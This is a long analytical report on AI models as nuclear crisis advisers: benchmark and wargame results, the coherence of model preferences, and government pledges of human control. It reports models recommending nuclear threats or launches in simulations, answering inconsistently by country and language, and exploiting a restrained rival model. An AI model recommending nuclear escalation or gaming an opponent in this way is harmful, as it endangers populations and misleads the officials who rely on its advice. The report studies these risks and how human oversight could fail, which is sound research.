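| Context prompt | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Planning prompt | 4.61 | 28% |
| De-escalation prompt | 2.76 | 57% |

Making the model consider de-escalation before acting reduced escalation a lot, whereas telling it about escalation had little effect. With the original prompt and temperature, the countries took about six nuclear actions in total across the ten games. With the de-escalation prompt, they took none. Escalation still increased over the 14 days, but the escalation score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

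Lowering the temperature helps only if the model's most likely choice is a good one. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model has a 95 per cent chance of negotiating and a 5 per cent chance of launching a nuclear attack. It would attack about once in 20 turns, while at a temperature near zero it would always negotiate. But if the chance of an attack were 55 per cent, lowering the temperature to near zero would make it attack every time.

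The test may also exaggerate what one government could achieve. All eight countries used the same model with the same changes, so each faced seven calmer neighbours. A real government could change only its own adviser. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 stayed restrained for 40 turns against itself, but Claude and Gemini took advantage of this and beat it in every game without a deadline.

Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they tested only one model and didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims. An adviser that always recommended concessions would do very well on their score. They chose a model with little safety training because they expected it to be hard to restrain, and they conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that a cautious user can cut a model's escalation by more than half by adding fewer than 50 words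 to the prompt. But a user who wants a more aggressive recommendation can presumably get one just as easily.

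## Do language models' answers reflect stable preferences?

The earlier arithmetic describes an adviser with a utility function, whose advice changes at a definite break-even probability. It applies to a language model only to the extent that the model chooses as if it were following a single utility function. If the model does choose this way, researchers could estimate its break-even probability by asking it about many different crises, and officials could decide whether they accept that threshold. Otherwise, the model has no fixed threshold, and good answers in testing are weak evidence of what it will recommend later.

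A model with stable preferences should pass at least these tests:

- It gives the same answer when someone repeats the question.
- It gives the same answer when the options appear in a different order.
- It gives the same answer after a harmless rewording.
- Its preferences don't run in a circle. A model that prefers a blockade to talks, an air strike to a blockade, and talks to an air strike has no possible table of scores, because each option would need a higher score than the one before it.

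Some variation is compatible with stable preferences, since even a careful person may waver between two options that are almost equally good.

### Asking the same question again

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* is the largest of these tests on nuclear questions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, built it from 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. Seventy-six scenarios concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest concern arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to build them. The team inserted different countries and extra sentences to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses.

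The prompts told each model that it was an adviser, whereas the models in Payne's tournament played leaders. In the escalation scenarios, each model advised a nuclear-armed state and had five options: not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. In one scenario, where China had destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes, Gemini recommended a nuclear threat and rejected a first strike as disproportionate.

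The nuclear-option rate is the share of answers that choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The table gives the results for escalation.

| Model | Nuclear-option rate | Nuclear use alone | All five runs agree | Nuclear in some runs but not others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
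| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |

Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Each model chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of its answers and nuclear use in less than 2 per cent. Even a threat can raise the enemy's fear of attack, and Jensen and colleagues worry that software that suggests threats so often could make them seem normal.

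All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. That is roughly the rate expected if each answer had an 85 per cent chance of being the model's usual one. On 24 per cent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an official who asked once could have received either. On 11 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in at least one run and no escalation in another. DeepSeek gave 78 per cent of its nuclear answers on prompts where it gave non-nuclear answers in other runs.

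The options appeared in a new random order in each of the five runs, so the runs were not exact repeats. Order probably explains little of the disagreement about escalation, since each model chose each of the five positions between 17 and 23 per cent of the time. It mattered more in arms control, where there were only two options and Llama picked the second one 65 per cent of the time. A model would produce the same figure if it answered 70 per cent of the questions based on their content and took the second option in the rest. Although Jensen and colleagues don't consider order a major concern, this effect is large given that order should not affect the answers.

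A model can also be consistent without being restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and chose nuclear use most often. No human experts answered the same questions, so nobody knows how consistently officials would answer them.

Real advice usually comes as text, which is harder to compare than choices among fixed options. For *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models from 2023 and 2024 for written recommendations in a crisis near Taiwan. They scored how much the answers differed, from 0 for identical to 1 for unrelated. In a separate test, replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, and changing the meaning produced an average of 0.37, so the researchers treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign that answers differed somewhat in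 substance.

All five models exceeded that level when asked the same question repeatedly. Even at a temperature of zero, harmless rewording changed their answers. This suggests that lowering the temperature can hide instability without removing it, because a user would rarely phrase a question exactly the same way twice.

However, two different answers may reflect the same preference. In Shrivastava and colleagues' printed example, GPT-4 recommended talks through the United Nations and withdrawing a damaged destroyer. In another run, it recommended a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline to the other side and money for automated defences. The pair scored 0.73, but a president could follow most of both recommendations. The models were also more consistent when the crisis had narrowed to a specific incident, which left fewer reasonable things to suggest. Varying choices among the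 benchmark's fixed options are better evidence of unstable preferences, because a model can't consistently recommend both threatening a nuclear attack and not escalating.

### Changing the country and the wording

The models answered the same scenario very differently depending on which country they were advising. The average nuclear-option rate was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. GLM's rate was 55 per cent for North Korea and 13 per cent for the United States. Claude was the only model whose rate was not highest for North Korea.

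Advice that differs by country isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a country's name carries information about its forces and policies. A state with weak conventional forces, for example, may have more reason to threaten nuclear use. In a small sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The researchers therefore don't call the differences bias. But testing how a model advises the United States can't establish how it would advise Pakistan.

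Adding sentences to the prompts had a smaller effect. One version of each escalation prompt added that the threat was existential and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the nuclear-option rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM, and had no statistically significant effect on the other five models. Another version, which mentioned a tactical strike instead of a strategic one, had a significant effect only on DeepSeek.

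A model with a stable utility function might also react to the first of these sentences, because a threat to the nation's survival increases the loss from being attacked and so lowers the break-even probability. The second, that some officials favour a strike, is a weaker reason to recommend one. The benchmark always added the two sentences together, so its results can't show which of them the models responded to.

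### Changing the language

Translation comes closer to a change that should not affect the answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Rian Touchent ran the oranium game on nine models in four languages, 30 times for each version. The country they advised had nuclear weapons, and its rival could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two countries were level, it launched in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. Language made little difference when the country was losing badly, with launch rates of 97 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Japanese.

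Touchent then specified the language in which Sonnet had to reason. The table shows how often it launched when the country was already winning.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language of reasoning affected the launch rate more than the language of the prompt did. The top left figure, 93 per cent, is as troubling as the contrast between languages, because adding an instruction to reason in English to a prompt already in English raised the rate to that level from 40 per cent.

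The prompts didn't mention civilians or morality, but Sonnet raised such concerns more often in Japanese. Even in English, it launched only once in the 13 runs where its reasoning included moral words, compared with 11 times in the other 17. The weight Sonnet gave to foreign deaths seems to have depended on the language. A single utility function can't account for that, unless the adviser can infer something about the users or the consequences from the language.

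The explanation warrants caution because another Claude model translated the prompts and Touchent chose the list of moral words after looking at the answers. However, the effect also appeared in the other two Claude models and in Gemini Pro 3.1, which launched in 53 per cent of English runs and 13 per cent of Japanese ones when its side was winning. The other five models passed this test of consistency because they launched in most runs whatever the language.

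### Answers outside the menu

A model forced to pick from a list may choose something it would not otherwise recommend. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "none of the above" to a small sample of prompts. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 about the other subjects. The 14 arms control answers that chose it all proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

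Two of the researchers independently compared the 40 alternatives with what the same model had usually chosen from the original list. Both judged 20 of them to be closest to that usual choice, and only one researcher did so for another eight. Of the remaining 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. Only one of the 40 included anything nuclear. The fixed list therefore doesn't seem to cause the nuclear answers by itself, but 12 alternatives on escalation are too few to be sure.

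Other omissions could matter more. The benchmark has no option to consult allies, send a private signal or ask for more information, even though a short wait for better evidence was often the best choice in the earlier examples. Each prompt is a single question in English, while a real crisis involves follow-up questions. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the model versions they tested, several of which now have successors.

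### Estimating implicit weights

Even if a model has no written utility function, researchers can change one fact at a time and measure how much its answer changes. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, did this with a conjoint experiment, a survey method that varies several features at once. He wrote five stories about a possible invasion and gave each of seven factors a high and a low value, which made 640 versions. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored each version 100 times from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade), and the average score was 35.

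| Factor | Low value | High value | Average effect of the high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic support | 25% | 65% | +25.6 |
| Probability of victory | 30% or less | 70% or more | +22.9 |
| International condemnation | Limited | Universal | −8.9 |
| Deaths among own forces | 1,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic loss | 2% of GDP or less | 5% or more | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths in the invaded country | 5,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
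| Window of opportunity | Stable for a year | Closing soon | +1.1 |

The last effect was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but the others were. High domestic support and a high probability of victory together raised the score by 48 points.

Chupilkin is concerned that civilian deaths had the smallest effect of the four negative consequences. But the size of each effect depends on the values he chose. If the cut-offs are taken literally, the high value adds 9,000 deaths among the country's own forces but only 5,000 among foreign civilians. Each extra thousand deaths then lowers the score by about 0.8 for soldiers and 1.1 for civilians, so civilian deaths have the larger effect. The experiment shows which changes affected this model's answers, but it can't establish how much weight the model gives to a life.

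The effects also depended on one another. Deaths among the country's own forces lowered the score by 10.4 points when domestic support was high, but by only 4.8 when it was low. This may be a real interaction, or scores near the bottom may just have had little room to fall. The model's answers varied most from run to run when victory was likely and support was high, which was also when it was most inclined to invade.

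Chupilkin also ran one of the stories, a war over spheres of influence, on four other models and calls the results remarkably consistent, though the figures fit that description poorly. The average score ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, and domestic support raised GPT-4o's score by 1 point and Sonnet's by 19. Sonnet's score fell by 8 points when victory was more likely and rose by 19 when the window was closing.

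The prompts told the models to act as the country's leader, so the scores may partly reflect predictions of what leaders do. That could explain the large effect of domestic support. The stories are also about invasion, so they don't show how a model would weigh using nuclear weapons.

### The case for coherent utilities

Despite all this variation, larger models may have fairly coherent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They posed each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

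P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the gap between the means, measured against the noise, into a probability. If hold has a mean 10 points above strike and both have a standard deviation of 5, the model picks hold 92 per cent of the time. If the gap is only 2 points, it picks hold 61 per cent of the time, and five runs would all agree only about 9 per cent of the time. Disagreement between runs therefore doesn't rule out a single underlying ranking.

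The ranking fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in less than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as the break-even formula requires. In answer to open-ended questions, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

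The fitted utilities can imply weights that a model's direct answers would contradict. Mazeika and colleagues found that, in GPT-4o's choices, one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. Advice from a model with such weights would depend on a value of *w* that nobody had chosen.

Others have repeated the main result. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven newer models correctly predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices set aside for testing. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and how the models behave. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Yamin and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their actual choices and found only moderate internal coherence.

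Combining a model's answers from both orders of the options, as Mazeika and colleagues did, can make the model look more coherent than it is. A model that always picks the first option would produce a tie, which looks like indifference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) more strictly treats a choice that changes with the order as a response to surface form, not a preference.

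### One ranking or several?

A utility function fitted to one set of outcomes may fail to predict choices about slightly different ones. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a test for this, which takes an outcome, identifies the property that makes it more or less worth choosing, and weakens or strengthens that property step by step. A model with coherent preferences should rank the versions in order of the property's strength. Such tests matter for nuclear advice because nobody can test a model on the exact crisis in which officials will consult it.

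*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the idea that a model has a single ranking of its options. It tests a condition called strong stochastic transitivity, under which a model that picks hold over a nuclear threat 70 per cent of the time, and a threat over a strike 80 per cent, should pick hold over a strike at least 80 per cent of the time. Every model tested broke this condition significantly often, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same.

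This rules out a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every option, but not the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used, which lets the noise differ between options. Suppose hold, threat and strike have mean utilities of 10, 5 and 0, and standard deviations of 1, 1 and 20. Hold then beats threat almost always, threat beats strike 60 per cent of the time, and hold beats strike 69 per cent of the time. That breaks the condition even though the mean utilities never change. The paper's other finding, that several hidden rankings predict the choices better than one, is harder for Mazeika and colleagues to answer.

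Expected utility also depends on how much better one outcome is than another, because the sizes of these gaps determine the break-even probability. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) broadly supports treating models as having stable preferences, but finds that the order of those preferences is more stable than their intensity. The instability shows only when a model is close to indifferent. Striking and holding are equally good at the break-even probability, so a small change in intensity would alter the advice there.

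Asking a language model for scores and putting them into a separate expected-utility program may not avoid the problem. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this approach on choices of flights, apartments and hotels. They asked six models for numerical judgments of a person's preferences, such as how much she would pay, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. There is little reason to expect better scores for the outcomes of a nuclear war.

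These results make it reasonable to say that a model has tendencies, especially when one option is much better than another. They don't support calculating a break-even probability from a model's answers and relying on that number in a crisis.

### Random answers and uncertainty about values

A model whose answers vary at random differs from an adviser that is uncertain about its users' values. Suppose the chance of attack is 0.1, and a model follows the own-population function in 80 per cent of runs and the forces-only function in the other 20 per cent. It recommends strike only in the forces-only runs, but over ten consultations there is an 89 per cent chance that it does so at least once.

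An adviser that gave the same two functions credences of 80 and 20 per cent and averaged them would recommend hold every time, because hold is better by 30 under the first and worse by only 5 under the second. An adviser that deferred to the user on values would show her that the two functions favour different options. The random model gives her only one answer, so she can't tell that the next run might recommend the opposite.

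*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a model that makes errors in following one moral ranking and a model that samples its choices from many rankings. It suggests that a model's decisions ought to represent a range of permissible moral rankings. That may be a good aim across millions of conversations, but a president who asks once would receive an answer based on only one of those rankings.

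Asking the same question many times would show how much a model's answers vary, and Shrivastava and colleagues note that inconsistent answers can be a sign of low confidence. But the share of runs that recommend strike is not a credence. Lowering the temperature to near zero would make the random model recommend hold every time, without giving it any more information about what its users value. In the off-switch game, a machine has a reason to defer only if it takes account of its own uncertainty, and variation between runs doesn't show that a model does so.

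## Does human control protect against bad advice?

Governments usually respond to worries about AI and nuclear weapons by saying that a human will stay in control. Human control rules out a machine that launches weapons by itself, but it protects against bad advice only if humans also control the steps that produce the advice, or if the person who receives it can tell that it is wrong.

### What governments have promised

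When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) says this echoed a document that the United States, Britain and France submitted in 2022, during a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In that document, the three countries went further and promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, a phrase that also appears in the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022.

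Congress adopted a narrower principle in the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, which declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy calls for human action in carrying out the order, but it doesn't restrict the advice that leads to it.

In October 2026, India's delegate told a UN disarmament debate that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). This position is similar to the Lima statement's. At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have therefore endorsed some form of human control.

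None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the most widely supported text, UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated the weapons. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the UN press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

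The nuclear-armed states' reasons for their votes are less clear. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that these states found the language vague and feared it could restrict military development, but this Russian outlet is a weak source. RSIS, a research school in Singapore, attributes the votes to these states' long-standing concerns about other countries regulating their nuclear weapons.

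That explanation fits the votes on a more general resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed both texts, whereas Britain and France opposed only the nuclear one. Britain and France can't have objected just because the nuclear text covered more than the launch decision, since their own 2022 pledge also did. They may have objected more to other countries setting the rule than to its content.

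### Diplomacy since the resolution

At their most recent summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. But their declaration, reproduced in People's Daily's *Full text* (2026), does not mention AI.

The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a separate understanding between Trump and Xi that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers conventional operations as well as nuclear ones, but it may require less than the Lima statement, because a person who approved whatever a machine proposed would be involved in the decision without controlling it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep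 humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. They also still have to decide which operations count as major.

In early December 2026, 75 states without nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under full human control. They did so at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a report in Telugu.

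### What the wording covers

Most of these pledges would allow an AI adviser to do nearly everything except make the final choice.

| Pledge | Who supports it | What humans must control | Covers advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint document, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| Lima statement, 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
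| US defence act, fiscal year 2025 | United States | Carrying out the president's decision | No |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes |
| Indian statement, 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Trump-Xi understanding, 2026, as Bessent described it | United States, China | The launch of major military operations | No |

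In the earlier case of the president with twelve minutes to decide, software could choose the options she sees, rank them and estimate the probability of an attack. If she then picked the top-ranked option, the United States would still have kept the promise it made in Lima.

In a New York Times interview relayed by La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology says that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape everything leaders rely on to decide whether to launch. The commander of STRATCOM gave this view some support in March 2026, when he said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, where they help to analyse large streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), which quotes him, warns that faster processing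 could weaken human oversight of both war plans and the decisions based on them.

Even the broader pledges are hard to apply. If a program merges data from hundreds of sensors, human control might mean that an officer can inspect the raw data, that she can override the result, or only that she has switched the program on. According to Lokmat Times' *US Senate sounds alarm on China’s nuclear surge, AI war risks* (2025), Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control official, told a Senate committee that future talks must "flesh out exactly what that means". The New York Times found that no official talks had followed the Lima statement.

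War on the Rocks instead proposes a ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch. This would cover advice, because errors can go unnoticed even when a human makes the final decision. But the ceiling would be hard to enforce. Showing from experience alone that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 30,000 years without an accident. Engineers can assess civil reactors by combining the failure rates of individual parts, but applying this method to a nuclear decision would require knowing how often a president would accept bad advice, which nobody knows.

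### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

The most encouraging evidence is from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) points out that if he had, Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation.

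Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles than the five the system had reported. He also distrusted the system because it was new. His reasoning fits Bayes' rule, since an alarm showing five missiles was much more likely to come from a malfunction than from an all-out attack.

Petrov's case shows that a human can reject a machine's false warning under great pressure, but not that humans usually do. If officers in his position rejected false warnings only half the time, there would still have been an even chance that the 1983 warning would be rejected. Adding the false alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1980 makes four cases without a launch. Even if the people involved had only a 70 per cent chance of avoiding a launch in each case, they would avoid one in all four 24 per cent of the time. The record is also biased, because a false alarm that led to an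 all-out nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

A good reviewer must accept correct warnings too. Someone who dismissed every alarm would have made the same choice as Petrov. We don't know whether people who reject false warnings would recognise a true one, because they have never been tested in a nuclear attack.

Petrov's position in the chain of command is as important as his judgement, because he assessed the warning while leaders far above him decided whether to launch. If software had replaced him and passed the alarm on, Soviet leaders would still have made the final decision, so the change would have been compatible with the Lima statement. A pledge that covers only the final decision doesn't protect human assessment of warnings, which is the kind of control that worked in 1983.

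### A program that agreed with its users

The Soviet Union also had a program, VRYAN, that came close to being an AI adviser. It assessed the risk of an American first strike, which is the probability used in the break-even formula. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression. The resulting bias contributed to a nuclear scare later in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to the NATO exercise Able Archer.

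People controlled every step of this process, from choosing the data to reading the results and deciding how to respond. But a human reviewer is unlikely to catch an error that she shares. Petrov could reject his computer's warning because it conflicted with what he expected, whereas VRYAN's assessments matched what its users already believed.

### Automation bias

People may also accept a machine's advice when they have good reason to doubt it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a preregistered experiment on how people's knowledge of AI affects their use of its advice. In the experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a security setting.

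People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most knowledge. The results also depended on how difficult the task was, how overconfident people were, and whether the human or AI aid was described as highly competent.

The participants were members of the public, so the experiment can't show how generals or presidents would behave. But it suggests that a short briefing might be worse than none if it teaches a wary president just enough to trust the system. Telling her the system is highly accurate could add to the problem, even if that is true on average.

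Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI adviser wrongly recommends a strike in 2 out of 100 crises. A reviewer who rejects 90 per cent of these recommendations reduces the rate of wrongful strikes to 0.2 per cent of crises. If automation bias leads her to reject only 40 per cent, the rate is 1.2 per cent. A human has control in both cases but removes far less of the risk in the second. Similarly, in the off-switch game, leaving the choice to a human helps only if she makes few enough mistakes.

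### Experienced players in a nuclear crisis

People can also choose nuclear war without advice from AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran crisis games with 580 players, including military officers, officials and academics with relevant experience, and published the results in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). The games varied whether a team could hack the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable.

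Many players who could hack the enemy's system did so. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. Schneider and colleagues concluded that overconfidence in a cyberweapon encouraged attacks on the enemy's forces. In terms of the break-even formula, players who believed they could block retaliation had lowered their estimate of the losses they would suffer if they struck first.

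Vulnerability encouraged some players to automate the launch of their weapons or give subordinates advance permission to use them, though it didn't create an immediate incentive to strike first. These players feared losing the ability to retaliate if the enemy disabled their command system. A government could likewise promise human control in peacetime and then give it up during a crisis because it feared an attack on its communications.

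These players faced different scenarios from those given to the language models in the earlier tests, so the launch rates aren't comparable. But the results are a reason not to assume that human judgement is safe and only AI adds risk.

### Ninety seconds

A reviewer needs time to notice a mistake. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could help the United States cut its nuclear decision process, which usually takes 15 to 30 minutes, to 90 seconds or less, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. The New York Times included their claim in a November 2026 report on more than 100 recent Chinese studies of military AI.

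This claim is about what might happen, and Lautier stresses in *IA et nucléaire* that the reports contain no evidence of such an American capability. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* explains that the change would come before the launch order, in gathering and interpreting information.

Faster analysis can give the president more time to think, because it doesn't change when an incoming missile will arrive. If she has twelve minutes to decide, cutting the analysis from nine minutes to 90 seconds leaves her ten and a half minutes to think instead of three. She loses this benefit if officials treat the faster analysis as a reason to act sooner. In 1979 Brzezinski learned that a missile alarm was false about one minute before he would have called President Carter, and a process built to finish in 90 seconds might have ended before that news arrived.

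Chinese researchers are also worried about an American first strike. In 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese account of the New York Times report, former State Department analyst Gerald Brown says China fears AI would let the United States attack its weapons as soon as they left their hiding places or began to move. If China believed this, it would have more to lose by waiting after a warning, so launching would look worthwhile at a lower probability of attack.

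The belief could therefore be dangerous even if the 90-second figure is wrong. Marshall Billingslea, a former American arms control envoy, told the Senate hearing in December 2025 that China was moving towards launch on warning and that this created something like a "hair trigger". If American officials expect China to launch faster, they may feel they have less time too. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear, with each side reacting to what it thinks the other's software can do.

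Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said in October 2026 that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow, including in the nuclear domain", according to Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*. He also admitted it was difficult to say at what point people would really lose control. The institute's new centre on AI has funding from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, so these governments are at least paying for research into a question their pledges leave open.

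### The case for less human control

Some strategists think relying too much on human decisions could invite an attack. An enemy that could kill a country's leaders or cut their communications before they ordered retaliation might expect its first strike to go unanswered, even if the country's submarines survived.

The Soviet Union's answer was Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system worked in stages once someone had switched it on:

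1. Sensors looked for the radiation, ground shocks and changes in air pressure that a nuclear explosion would cause on Soviet territory.
2. If they detected an explosion, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership.
3. If it couldn't, it assumed that the leaders were dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

Under Perimeter, an official still made the final decision, so even that system could be compatible with a pledge like the Lima statement. But the official would have known little beyond what the machine reported, and would have had even less chance than a president to question it.

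Such a system arguably makes a crisis safer, because leaders who are sure that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Like secure submarines in the earlier launch formula, assured retaliation means that a real attack must be more probable before launching ranks first. The benefit disappears if the system can mistake an accident combined with a broken communications link for a nuclear attack.

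Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, because hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time to respond. Very few scholars support automating nuclear use. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who see many benefits in nuclear applications of AI, want to keep a human in the loop for targeting and use.

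### Are automated threats more credible?

Automation might also help a state to win a confrontation. Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power could be suicidal, so the enemy may not believe that a human leader would do it. A machine could be programmed to launch anyway. Schelling compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

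Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Either Putin kept control of the launch or an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a violation.

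In the first study, explicit threats had a much stronger effect than the vague one. The share of participants who thought nuclear use was more likely than not if NATO crossed the line was 35 per cent with the vague threat and 56 per cent with the explicit ones. Support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The further effect of automation was less consistent. In the table, "more credible" means that participants thought Russia was more likely to carry out the threat, and "more effective" means that they were less willing to cross the line.

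| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Automated threat more credible? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No significant difference |
| Automated threat more effective? | Yes | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accident seemed more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

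The first study may have exaggerated the effect, because participants read that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement from the later studies. They also showed each member of Parliament both explicit threats, in random order, to get more information from a small sample.

The politicians' answers are the hardest to explain. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent for both kinds of explicit threat, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, since nobody can bargain with it. Or they may have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down. The difference may also be due to chance, because the sample was small and the gap was only 0.18 points on the original seven-point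 scale.

In all three studies, participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, had also confirmed that the system was on. In this respect, the studies tested automation under the most favorable conditions, since a real government might suspect a bluff and have no way to check.

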